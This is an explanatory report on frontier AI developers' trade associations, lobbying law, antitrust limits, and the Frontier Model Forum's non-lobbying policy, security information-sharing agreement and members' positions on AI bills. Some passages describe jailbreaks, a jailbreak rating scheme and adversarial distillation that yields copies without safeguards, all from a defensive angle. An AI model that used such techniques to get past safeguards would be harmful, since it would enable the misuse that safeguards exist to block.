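# Coalitions of frontier AI developers as an alternative to broad technology associations

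## Trade associations, lobbying and the law on competitors acting together

A trade association is an organisation that companies fund to represent them jointly, mainly to government. Frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level, do most of their collective lobbying through associations that also include ticket resellers, chipmakers and construction companies. A tax on digital services concerns a large share of these members, whereas a rule on when a developer may release a very capable model would bind perhaps half a dozen. This difference is the reason to consider a narrow coalition, which would admit and represent only frontier developers.

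The Frontier Model Forum is an existing coalition of frontier AI developers. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum is a non-profit, founded in 2023, that works on safety and has a policy of not lobbying. Whether it or another small group could publicly take and defend a position on a specific bill depends partly on how associations arrive at positions and partly on lobbying and competition law.

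### What the broad associations do, and who belongs

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), founded in 1972, is a good example of a broad technology association. Its staff lobby officials in Washington, the US states, Brussels and London for its members, bring and join lawsuits against laws they think unconstitutional, and publish studies that estimate the industry's value in dollars. For a company that has only recently come to politicians' notice, joining such an association costs less than building the same operation itself. Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) reports that growing companies want a group like TechNet, another broad technology association, for support and to fight bills they dislike.

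Among frontier developers, Google publishes the fullest record of the groups it pays dues to. Its *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) names more than two hundred groups, many of them local chambers of commerce and think tanks. The national associations include TechNet, CCIA, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), NetChoice, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable. The list also includes the Frontier Model Forum.

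The developers' memberships overlap most visibly in TechNet. It has announced both OpenAI and Anthropic as members, and in mid-2026 executives from Google and Amazon sat on its Executive Council alongside executives from Intuit, Nasdaq, Etsy and Box. CCIA's *FTC v. Amazon Brief Amici Curiae* (2023) listed Meta as a member of NetChoice. TechNet says it represents over 100 companies, and its *Member Announcements* show how varied its members are. They include the ticket reseller StubHub, the exercise-tracking app Strava, the construction firm Clayco, and the College Board, which runs the SAT.

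### How an association settles its position

On paper, most associations are democracies. Egerod, Libgober and Thieme obtained the governing documents of 112 US business associations for *Who Governs the Business Association?* (2026), and found that about two-thirds give every regular member the same number of votes. Another 9% put all members on the board with one vote each. Only 10% tie votes to money or size, and 6% let the board choose its own successors. (The sample leans towards associations whose papers the tax authorities could still find, so the shares are rough.)

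Large companies can have more influence in a trade association than their single vote suggests. Of roughly 1,000 associations with data on dues, 87% charged different members different amounts, and in the median case the highest rate was nearly four times the lowest. Companies with a seat on an association's board had more than eight times the assets of other companies in their industry and were 25 percentage points more likely to lobby on their own. Egerod and colleagues also found that an association became more likely to lobby after a company that lobbies joined its board, but mainly where the new board member was large and where the same companies kept their seats year after year. A frontier developer of Google's size should therefore expect more than one vote's worth of influence in a broad association, but not control, because several other members are just as big.

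Egerod and colleagues think political scientists too readily accepted the older literature's claim that business associations act only when nearly all their members agree. Their counterexample is from 1962, when the board of the US Chamber of Commerce backed President Kennedy's Trade Expansion Act through an emergency resolution that members then had to ratify. Protectionists among the roughly one thousand delegates revolted, and the motion failed twice. The leadership put it to a third vote and it passed, though according to one protester, many delegates had left by then. The Chamber then lobbied hard for the bill, which became law. The National Association of Manufacturers, facing a similar split, took no position.

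The manufacturers' course is more natural for a broad association because members can leave. A member that loses an internal vote can stop paying, and an association that loses members also loses its claim to speak for a whole industry. Staff therefore look for wording that few members will fight. Members also tolerate some disagreement with the association's positions. Microsoft's *Guiding Participation in Public Policy Process* calls it unrealistic to expect any group's agenda to match its own everywhere, though the company refuses to support groups that spend heavily on working against its direct business interests. An association can thus be bland or mildly wrong on a member's main concern without losing that member.

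Two recent episodes mark out what frontier developers can get from such bodies. In March 2026 CCIA joined TechNet, SIIA and the software group BSA in a letter to the White House about the administration's dispute with Anthropic. The associations argued that designating any single American company a supply chain risk would have unintended consequences. Here was a broad group defending one developer, on a point that any member could imagine applying to itself. (A federal appeals court later found that the Pentagon had sufficient basis for the designation.)

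The other episode concerns the SANDBOX Act, Senator Ted Cruz's bill to let AI companies seek waivers from federal regulations. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes TechNet, ITI, NetChoice, SIIA and the US Chamber. Of the Forum's six members, only Meta and Microsoft appear under their own names. A company's absence from the list doesn't prove that it opposed the bill, because companies often let an association sign for them. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic were paying dues to a group that endorsed a major AI bill that neither company had endorsed in its own name.

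### Why a small group is easier to form and easier to break

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard argument for small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A favourable law benefits every firm in an industry, including those that did nothing to obtain it, so each firm would like the others to pay for the campaign. As Drope and Hansen put it in *New Evidence for the Theory of Groups*, common interests do not produce collective action unless something overcomes this incentive to free-ride.

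Suppose a rule is worth V in total to n equal firms, and the campaign for it costs C. Each firm gains V/n, so any one of them will pay for the entire campaign if V/n is greater than C. If V is $60 million and C is $5 million, each of six firms gains $10 million, so a single firm would fund the whole campaign and still profit. With a hundred firms, each gains $600,000, so none would fund it alone. Large associations solve this problem by selling members things that outsiders cannot have, such as industry data, discounts and access to events, and using the proceeds to pay for lobbying. Small groups have less need to do this, and their members can also see who has failed to contribute.

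Evidence from real associations weakly supports Olson. Egerod and colleagues compared association budgets with a standard index of how far a few firms dominate an industry. An index 1% higher went with a budget only 0.11% larger, a link they found surprisingly weak. Budgets are an imperfect measure of how well an industry organises, so this does not refute Olson, but it suggests that having few firms is far from enough for an industry to organise well.

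A small coalition also has a disadvantage, because each departure does more damage. If six companies pay equal dues and one leaves, the coalition loses a sixth of its income, while an association of a hundred would lose 1%. The loss of standing is worse. If Google left, for example, the other five developers could no longer tell a senator what frontier developers want, and the senator's staff would call Google to ask why it left. Each member therefore has close to a veto, so a small coalition still needs near-unanimity. Companies this size also give up little by leaving, because they have their own lobbyists and would benefit from any law the remaining members win.

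Large firms sometimes decide that a smaller body is worth the risk. In December 2017 the Financial Services Roundtable, then among the most prominent associations in US finance, changed its bylaws to admit only banks with at least $25 billion in assets, plus Visa and Mastercard. Some members thought that insurers, asset managers and regional banks had blurred its focus. The change forced out 37 companies, including State Farm, whose chief executive was due to become the Roundtable's next chairman. The Roundtable soon merged with another bank group to form the Bank Policy Institute. Egerod and colleagues point out that the change may have made the association more democratic internally, even though it became less representative of finance. Unlike frontier developers today, the big banks already had an association whose membership they could narrow.

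### What counts as lobbying

The federal definition of lobbying is narrower than the everyday sense of nearly any attempt to influence government, which matters when a body says it does not lobby. The U.S. Senate's text of the *Lobbying Disclosure Act* defines a "lobbying contact" as a spoken or written communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about federal legislation, rules, programmes, policy or Senate-confirmed appointments. Covered officials include the President, senior and policy-making appointees, members of Congress and congressional staff. "Lobbying activities" include these contacts and the planning and research intended to support them. A lobbyist is someone who is paid to make more than one contact for a client and spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying activities over a three-month period.

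The exceptions are generous. None of the following is a lobbying contact:

- testimony to a congressional committee
- a speech, article or report that is open to the public
- a written comment filed in a public proceeding
- a written answer to an official's request for specific information

An organisation could publish a paper endorsing a named bill and defend the bill at a hearing without making a lobbying contact, so it would have no lobbying to report under the Act. Sending someone to a senator's office to ask for a vote or an amendment, which is much of what associations are for, would be a lobbying contact. The Act covers only federal officials, and states such as California and New York have their own lobbying laws.

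When an association hires lobbyists, the Act treats the association, not its individual members, as the client. A company can therefore support a position through an association without being named as the client. A six-member coalition gives its members far less anonymity, because anyone can guess which companies support its position.

Most trade associations are "business leagues" under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, and the IRS allows them to lobby on matters germane to their purpose without risking their tax exemption. Under an IRS ruling reproduced by Tax Notes, a league qualifies even if advocating legislation is its only activity. A league that lobbies may have to tell members what share of their dues paid for lobbying, or else pay a tax on the spending. Accenture's *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships*, for example, lists $250,000 in dues to ITI, of which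 ITI attributed 18% to lobbying.

A business league that doesn't lobby has therefore chosen not to, and this choice is common. Of the 1,695 associations that Egerod and colleagues tracked, only 733 had registered to lobby the federal government at any time between 1998 and 2019.

### When competitors may agree, and when they may not

Frontier developers compete with one another, so any group they form brings competitors together regularly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the foundational US antitrust statute passed in 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Section 1 covers only agreements, so it does not cover a company's decision to delay a product on its own.

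Courts judge agreements between competitors under one of two tests. Under the per se rule, agreements to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers are illegal whatever their purpose or effect, and it is no defense that the prices were fair. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, where a court weighs the agreement's harms to competition against its benefits. The choice of test often decides the case, because only the rule of reason lets defendants justify their agreement.

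The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, or petitioning immunity, protects competitors from antitrust liability when they jointly seek government action, even if they aim to weaken other competitors. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued a group of railroads over a joint publicity campaign for laws against heavy trucks. The Supreme Court ruled for the railroads even though they had used deceptive methods and wanted to hurt a rival industry, reasoning that the Sherman Act regulates business and not politics. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended the protection to joint approaches to executive officials. In that case, a union and the large coal companies had pressed the Secretary of Labor for a minimum wage that smaller mines would struggle to pay.

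Antitrust immunity for petitioning government has two limits. It does not cover sham petitions, in which the petitioner does not care what the government decides and uses the process itself to harm a rival, for instance by filing baseless objections to every licence the rival applies for. The second limit concerns private standards, so it bears more directly on AI developers.

The leading case concerned electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through a building. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt into law almost word for word. In 1980 a maker of plastic conduit asked the association to approve its product. Steel conduit makers spent more than $100,000 to get 230 people to join the association and vote no. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits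 where to sit and when to vote, and the proposal lost 394 to 390. The plastic conduit maker sued, and a jury applying the rule of reason awarded it $3.8 million, which the law triples.

The steel makers claimed immunity on the ground that influencing the code was the surest way to influence the law. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim 7–2 in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). No government had given the association any official authority, and its members included companies that bought and sold conduit. When such companies agree on a standard, they implicitly agree not to trade in the products it excludes. The majority called the steel makers' conduct "commercial activity with a political impact". A company that helps decide a private standard in which it has an economic interest, rather than only arguing for one, has no immunity for the harm the standard does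 by itself in the market.

The opinion also lists conduct that would remain open to antitrust challenge even if companies sincerely hoped to influence the government. Companies may not agree on a price because they plan to propose it to a regulator, or jointly cut output to dramatise their industry's troubles and spur legislation. The two dissenters objected that bodies which write safety codes for governments to adopt would now work under threat of lawsuits. The majority replied that such bodies do well under the rule of reason if they rely on expert judgement and keep interested members from steering the result. However, A&O Shearman's *Sixth Circuit Applies Noerr-Pennington to Private Standard-Setting Organization* describes a later appeals ruling that extended immunity to a private standards body because the harm flowed from the government's own adoption of a standard.

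Antitrust law treats frontier developers differently when they lobby for a rule than when they agree among themselves to follow it, even if the wording is identical. Six developers might, for example, draft a bill that bars any company from releasing a model above a certain level of capability until an outside evaluator has tested it. They have full immunity when they lobby Congress together for the bill, even if they know that smaller rivals could never afford the tests. If Congress passes it, the restraint on trade is the government's. If the same six instead sign the same text as a contract, they have agreed not to sell certain products until a condition is met, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies. A court would have to decide which legal test to apply and might uphold the agreement, but the developers could not avoid that inquiry by saying they hoped Congress would follow their example.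 How this applies to actual AI safety agreements is disputed.

Joint lobbying is among the safer things that competitors can do together, because their requests to Congress are immune from antitrust liability. Antitrust law therefore gives a coalition of frontier developers little reason to keep quiet about a bill. The risk comes from other conversations around the lobbying, such as a discussion in the same meeting about who will release what and when, which the immunity does not cover.

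### Five questions for each case

Coalitions in AI and in other industries have run into these constraints in different combinations, and the same five questions make them comparable.

1. Could the body take a position on a named bill or rule? General principles are a weaker test, because members who disagree about every clause of a bill can usually sign the same principles.
2. Did members hold to the position when it cost them something, such as a customer, a regulator's goodwill or an advantage over a rival?
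3. Was the joint action legally safe? A petition to government starts from immunity, and a private agreement on conduct does not.
4. Did members stay in the broad association? A company that keeps paying a group which lobbies the other way is funding both sides of the argument.
5. Did the coalition affect the outcome? This one is the hardest to answer, since bills pass and fail for many reasons and coalitions like to claim credit. The best evidence is a change in a text, or in an official's position, that follows the coalition's request and has no more obvious cause.

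## The Frontier Model Forum and its policy against lobbying

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Earlier that month the same four companies, along with Meta, Amazon and Inflection, had agreed to voluntary safety commitments with the White House. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invited Congress to regulate the industry. In a Fortune article, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, Confino (2023) thought the new body might be "the first true A.I. lobby".

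The Frontier Model Forum now says on its website that it "does not engage in lobbying". Whether that is accurate depends on the definition of lobbying. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told Confino that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count. The Forum lobbies by that standard, since it regularly tells federal agencies what they should do. But its published dealings with government fit within the Lobbying Disclosure Act's exceptions for testimony and public comments.

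### Who can join

In their founding announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, the four companies defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this definition would not let any company qualify for long, because a new model becomes an existing one on release. By September 2024 the Forum had adopted a more workable definition: a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on standard benchmarks or on tests for high-risk capabilities. In December 2026, for example, a model qualifies if it outperforms every model that was already in wide use in December 2025, even if rivals released better ones in the summer of 2026. The Forum says it made the definition deliberately loose so that more companies could contribute.

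Besides capability, the Frontier Model Forum requires each member to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. Each member must have a review process that can delay or suspend a release, and must support outside safety research. It must also take part in the Forum's work and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

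These conditions address two weaknesses of small coalitions. A company that thinks the dangers of advanced AI are imaginary can't join without contradicting itself in public, so members start with more agreement than those of a broad association like TechNet, which includes a ticket reseller. The three-year commitment also makes a sudden exit harder, though a member could still withdraw in practice by paying its fees but sending no one to meetings.

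Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, when it described itself as the only industry-supported body dedicated to the safety of frontier models. It still had six members in June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI has never joined, so the Forum could not claim to speak for every American frontier developer even if its members all agreed.

Meta may have left the Forum since then, but the only sign of this is weak. In November 2026 the Forum released a scheme for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, includes endorsements from executives at five members but none from Meta. If Meta's three-year commitment began when it joined, it runs until May 2027.

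### Board, money and output

Each member of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one director, so Anthropic has the same vote as Google. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists the six directors and their jobs, and four of them work in policy or public affairs. Michael Sellitto is head of global affairs at Anthropic, Owen Larter runs frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind, Polina Zvyagina directs AI policy at Meta, and Sasha Baker heads national security policy at OpenAI. The Forum has people who know how to make a case to government, but they make it for their own employers.

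The Forum's finances are modest. In its first year, July 2023 to June 2024, members paid $2 million in dues and the Forum spent just over $1 million, according to its tax return on Siviq, a website that reproduces the returns of American non-profits. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, started in October 2023 and made his first hire the following March. Legal fees were $202,278, nearly a fifth of all spending and more than double the wages of the staff below Meserole.

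Income rose to $3 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Both totals would fit equal dues of $500,000 per member, from four members at first and then six. If members do pay equal dues, the Forum is unusual, because most associations charge large members more. Each member would also be paying twice what Accenture paid ITI in 2024, though $500,000 is still very little for companies of this size.

On the return's lobbying schedule, the Forum ticked the box for organisations whose only lobbying was in-house and cost $2,000 or less. An association within that limit does not have to tell its members what share of their dues paid for lobbying. An association that spent nothing would tick the same box as one that spent $2,000, so the answer is consistent with the Forum's statement but doesn't prove it. The return also covers a year in which the Forum had hardly any staff who could have lobbied.

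Most of the Frontier Model Forum's work is technical. By September 2026, its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool that the Forum's four founders and several philanthropies set up in late 2023. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses.

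The same page lists five public comments and one appearance before Congress. All five comments went to federal bodies that had asked for views on a strategy, a draft or a technical problem. The Forum lists no comments to a state legislature or a foreign government, and none on a bill.

When the Forum began, the technology news site Futurism called it "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules with fines or prosecutions. The Forum still publishes good practice and leaves it to members to follow it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan a separate standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

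### Where informing ends and advocating begins

Three of the Forum's submissions show how it applies its policy. In early 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, a national strategy it published that July. In its *FMF Response* (2025), dated 14 March, the Forum asked the government to keep investing in ways to measure what AI models can do and to manage their risks. It recommended the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and the Energy Department's laboratories for this work. It also asked for continued support for national security testing, including test facilities at Sandia National Laboratories, and closer ties with foreign bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

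An ordinary trade association would call this advocacy, because the Forum was asking for public money and particular programmes. It opened its case for international standards by crediting the first Trump administration with recognising their importance. But it took no position on whether developers should have to test their models, who should pay when a model causes harm, or whether federal law should override state laws. The only government testing of new models it discussed was voluntary.

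The second submission is more technical. NIST was drafting a standard for testing and evaluating AI systems of every kind, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025) sent comments on the outline on 12 September. It mainly argued that general-purpose models need separate guidance. A program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays has one kind of input and a narrow range of outputs, so engineers can specify in advance what to test, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might be able to do. The Forum therefore recommended an appendix on such models, drawing on its own technical reports and similar work, and suggested that NIST feed the draft into the international standards process.

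This advice is useful, and it also serves the members' interests. A standard based on practices that six companies already follow would cost those companies less to meet than it would cost others.

The Forum also asked NIST to say more about marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If a model gives the same instructions as a library book, its marginal risk is low. This is a sensible way to assess a single model, but the result depends heavily on the baseline, which for the Forum includes other AI applications as well as non-AI tools. Each new model may add only a little danger compared with the previous month's best model, even if a long series of them adds a great deal. Choosing the baseline is partly a policy decision, although it appears here in a list of technical suggestions.

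On 4 June 2026, Meserole testified before a House Homeland Security subcommittee responsible for cybersecurity. In his written statement, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he said he would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures". He explained that as models grow more powerful, the public and policymakers need trusted channels through which companies can tell them about capabilities and risks. In a footnote, he added that the Forum has a policy against lobbying.

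Much of the rest of Meserole's testimony was informational. He told the subcommittee that the latest models' ability to find and exploit software flaws should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic reported 93% for its Mythos model soon afterwards.

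He then asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share with one another under antitrust and export control law. (US export rules can treat showing controlled technical information to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers.) He also asked for clarity about when sensitive information that a company volunteers to an agency could become public.

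Meserole also advised policymakers to strengthen existing information-sharing channels rather than create new ones, which came close to taking a side on a pending proposal. The AI Action Plan had called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, through which companies would exchange warnings with one another and the government. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington national security research institute, wanted the administration to speed it up. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) noted that an official had admitted in February that the centre had no timeline. Meserole did not mention the centre, but he was speaking to a subcommittee that oversees the department's cybersecurity agency, and the Forum runs one of the existing channels he wanted to strengthen.

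The words "should" and "recommend" appear throughout these submissions, so the Forum's policy allows it to give advice. The Forum tells the government what to fund, measure and clarify, but it does not say what the law should require of developers, and it does not endorse or oppose bills. Because it has chosen this limit, the Forum fails the first of the five tests, which is whether a body can take a position on a named bill.

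The policy is also stricter than federal lobbying law. Under that law, Meserole could have endorsed a bill by name in his testimony, and the Forum would not have had to report it.

### The information-sharing agreement

The channel that Meserole wanted to protect is partly private. In March 2025, all six members signed an agreement that lets them warn one another about security problems. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on what they could exchange and what legal protections they needed. It had also tried out the idea on already public material. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

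The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt the data that a developer trains on.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who might be behind them and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern:** things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a chemical weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

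Suppose researchers at one member company find a prompt that makes their model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The same prompt may work on a rival's model. The agreement allows, but does not require, the researchers to share the prompt with the other five companies, which can then test their own models and fix the problem before somebody else finds it.

The agreement's first legal safeguard is its narrow scope, which limits sharing to managing serious risks to national security and public safety. Antitrust law does not forbid competitors to exchange information, but an exchange can break the law if it helps them coordinate on prices or output. Sharing a jailbreak reveals little about a company's commercial plans, but telling rivals about an unreleased model's dangerous capabilities also tells them something about the next product. The Forum says that its legal and technical systems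 keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which a legitimate scientist or a would-be attacker might ask. The update gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often members share information or whether one company supplies most of it.

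The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement began with only its own members, although its *FMF Information Sharing* page describes a mandate to connect industry, civil society and government. In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with outsiders, starting with other frontier AI companies.

The jailbreak ratings released in November address the problem that companies exchanging warnings may judge the same warning very differently. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the technique is to use and to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likened the scheme to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use to rank software flaws. The Forum is taking public comments on the scheme until 21 December 2026.

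### Sharing evidence of model copying

The agreement's hardest legal test came from a commercial dispute over distillation, which is training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer asks a powerful "teacher" model many questions and trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the answers, which costs far less than building the same abilities from scratch. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation is adversarial when someone copies another developer's model without permission.

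The Forum treats such copying as a safety problem because the copy can acquire the original model's abilities without its safeguards. If the original refuses to help with a cyberattack, the copy could still agree to. The argument is reasonable, and it also serves companies that are losing money to cheap imitations.

Google and OpenAI each described the problem of distillation attacks on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic did so on 23 February, the day the Forum published its brief. FDD reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of such attacks that month. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025, and repeated it in a letter to a House committee. The Forum could therefore support its members' account of the danger with a technical paper and leave it to them to write to Congress.

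On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked copying. FDD describes a plan to detect copying attempts together and report on them publicly. Cooperation should make copying easier to detect, because someone who spreads questions across many accounts at several companies may look like an ordinary customer to each of them.

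Sharing information about customers also raises antitrust concerns. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which share responsibility for enforcing US antitrust law, said that exchanging information about cyber threats was unlikely to break it. FDD points out that their statement did not give the same assurance about information that reveals business details or affects prices. A virus signature contains no such information, but evidence of distillation may include who bought access to a model, how much they used and what they asked it, which is close to a record of a company's sales. A joint decision to cut off a suspected copier would raise a further problem, since competitors who agree not to deal with a customer can face a boycott claim.

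FDD says that this gap has made the companies cautious and expects it to hamper their cooperation. It does not identify a specific warning that anyone withheld, so the size of the effect is unknown. The uncertainty remained in June, when Meserole wrote in a footnote to his request for antitrust guidance that clarity on adversarial distillation would be "especially valuable".

Other organisations asked for more than the Forum, which described the legal problem to Congress and left it to others to name a statute that would fix it. FDD called on the two enforcement agencies to issue a new opinion on distillation, and on Congress to amend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 so that it explicitly covers AI companies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* that industry's own defences are necessary but insufficient, and made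 a case for government intervention. Proposals for an antitrust safe harbour go further still, because they would protect a defined class of agreements between developers.

### Reasons for staying out, and the main objection

Meserole says the Forum does not advocate because people must be able to trust what it tells them. If he warns a committee that AI agents can now find serious software flaws on their own, legislators will take the warning more seriously when he is not also asking for their votes. The argument has some force, but there are limits to how neutral the Forum can look. Even if it never lobbies, a sceptical legislator will notice that its member companies fund it and choose its board.

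Disagreement among the members is probably a second reason for the policy, though Meserole did not give it. Only two of the six endorsed Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act under their own names. If the Forum took positions, it would have had to either endorse the bill against the wishes of some members or announce that it had no view. Because the policy rules out lobbying, the board doesn't have to argue over each new bill.

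These two reasons are hard to tell apart because both lead the Forum to stay quiet on divisive bills. An issue on which the members agree is a better test. Model copying comes close, since several members say they are victims of it and none has an obvious reason to defend it. Even on this issue, the Forum asked for guidance and did not back a particular law, which is modest evidence that the policy is more than a way to avoid quarrels.

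Legal caution probably explains less of the policy against lobbying. Petitioning immunity generally protects joint lobbying from antitrust liability, so lobbying would be legally safer than some of the information-sharing that the Forum already does. Lawyers might still prefer a short agenda, since every extra topic gives the companies another chance to stray into discussing release dates.

The main objection to the policy is that it leaves the debate over legislation to groups that do lobby. Several broad associations endorsed the SANDBOX Act, but a senator who wanted to know whether frontier developers as a group could accept the bill had no single organization to ask. The senator could ask six companies separately or rely on associations in which those companies are a small minority. The Forum probably knows more about testing frontier models than any of these associations, but it will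 not say whether a bill that requires such tests is a good one.

Fagan's comments in 2023 suggest a partial answer. He argued that regulators will always know less than the companies that build the technology and will have to use what those companies tell them. On this view, the Forum has influence without endorsing anything. If NIST adopts its approach to marginal risk, or a legislature borrows its definition of a frontier model, the Forum will have helped to write the rules. But this influence mostly affects how developers would test their models. The members speak for themselves, or through their broad associations, on whether the law should require this testing.

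The need for a trusted source of information is a good reason to keep lobbying out of the Forum, but the same companies could still set up a second body to lobby, with its own staff and budget. They could easily afford one, though they would first have to agree on what to lobby for.

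## Where the Forum's members disagree on AI regulation

A lobbying body for frontier developers would need its members to agree on whether to support or oppose a bill. Since 2024, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum have had several chances to take positions, in letters to legislators, statements to reporters and, in one case, a document they could sign or refuse to sign. Their responses give a rough idea of how often such a body could have taken a joint position.

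### Six measures

California's SB 1047 caused the first serious dispute among the developers over a US bill. It would have required companies that train the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that state legislators then moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly because of the controversy.

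Three of the later bills became law, and they are very similar. California's SB 53, from September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York passed its RAISE Act the same year and then brought it into line with California's law. Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The Illinois law's main addition is a compulsory outside audit, starting in 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

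SB 315 applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law firm Akerman estimates that perhaps a dozen companies qualify. Such laws therefore regulate almost exactly the companies that a narrow coalition would represent.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act, including those on copyright and safety.

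Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, has been proposed in several forms. A 2025 Senate draft would have barred states from passing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate struck the ban. The main proposal of 2026 is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to back a bill that preempted state laws. Trahan agreed to a version that also sets federal safety rules.

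The table lists the position each company has taken in its own name. A company marked "None known" may not be neutral, since its trade associations can lobby while it stays quiet.

| Measure | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | None known | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Opposed | Opposed | None known | Opposed |
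| SB 53 (California, 2025) | None known | Endorsed before passage | None known | Called it a positive step after signing | None known | Asked for changes, endorsed later |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed | Signed |
| Federal preemption (2025–26) | None known | Opposed the 2025 freeze; wants a federal floor | In favour | Criticised the "patchwork" of state rules | None known | In favour |
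| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | None known | Welcomed after signing | None known | None known | None known | Welcomed after signing |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | None known | Endorsed before passage | Did not answer reporters | Did not answer reporters | None known | Endorsed before passage |

Some of these positions changed. Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this. In August 2025, while SB 53 was pending, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking that California treat developers that had signed the EU code or a federal testing agreement as complying with its rules. Gizmodo reports that the company "ultimately endorsed" the law.

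The quickest reversal came in Illinois. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing bills there, Munis (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI's bill, SB 3444, would have shielded frontier developers from some liability for catastrophes. By mid-May, both companies supported SB 315. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) describes months of private talks, during which both companies had hired lobbyists in the state capital. SB 315's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, had earlier backed a stricter bill that included rules on children's use of chatbots. She said she switched because of "recommendations and red lines" that came up in the negotiations. Anthropic also supported the stricter House version.

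SB 315 then passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5. Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that a trade organisation representing other AI companies opposed the bill, and that Google and Meta did not respond to requests for comment.

### How often could the members have spoken together?

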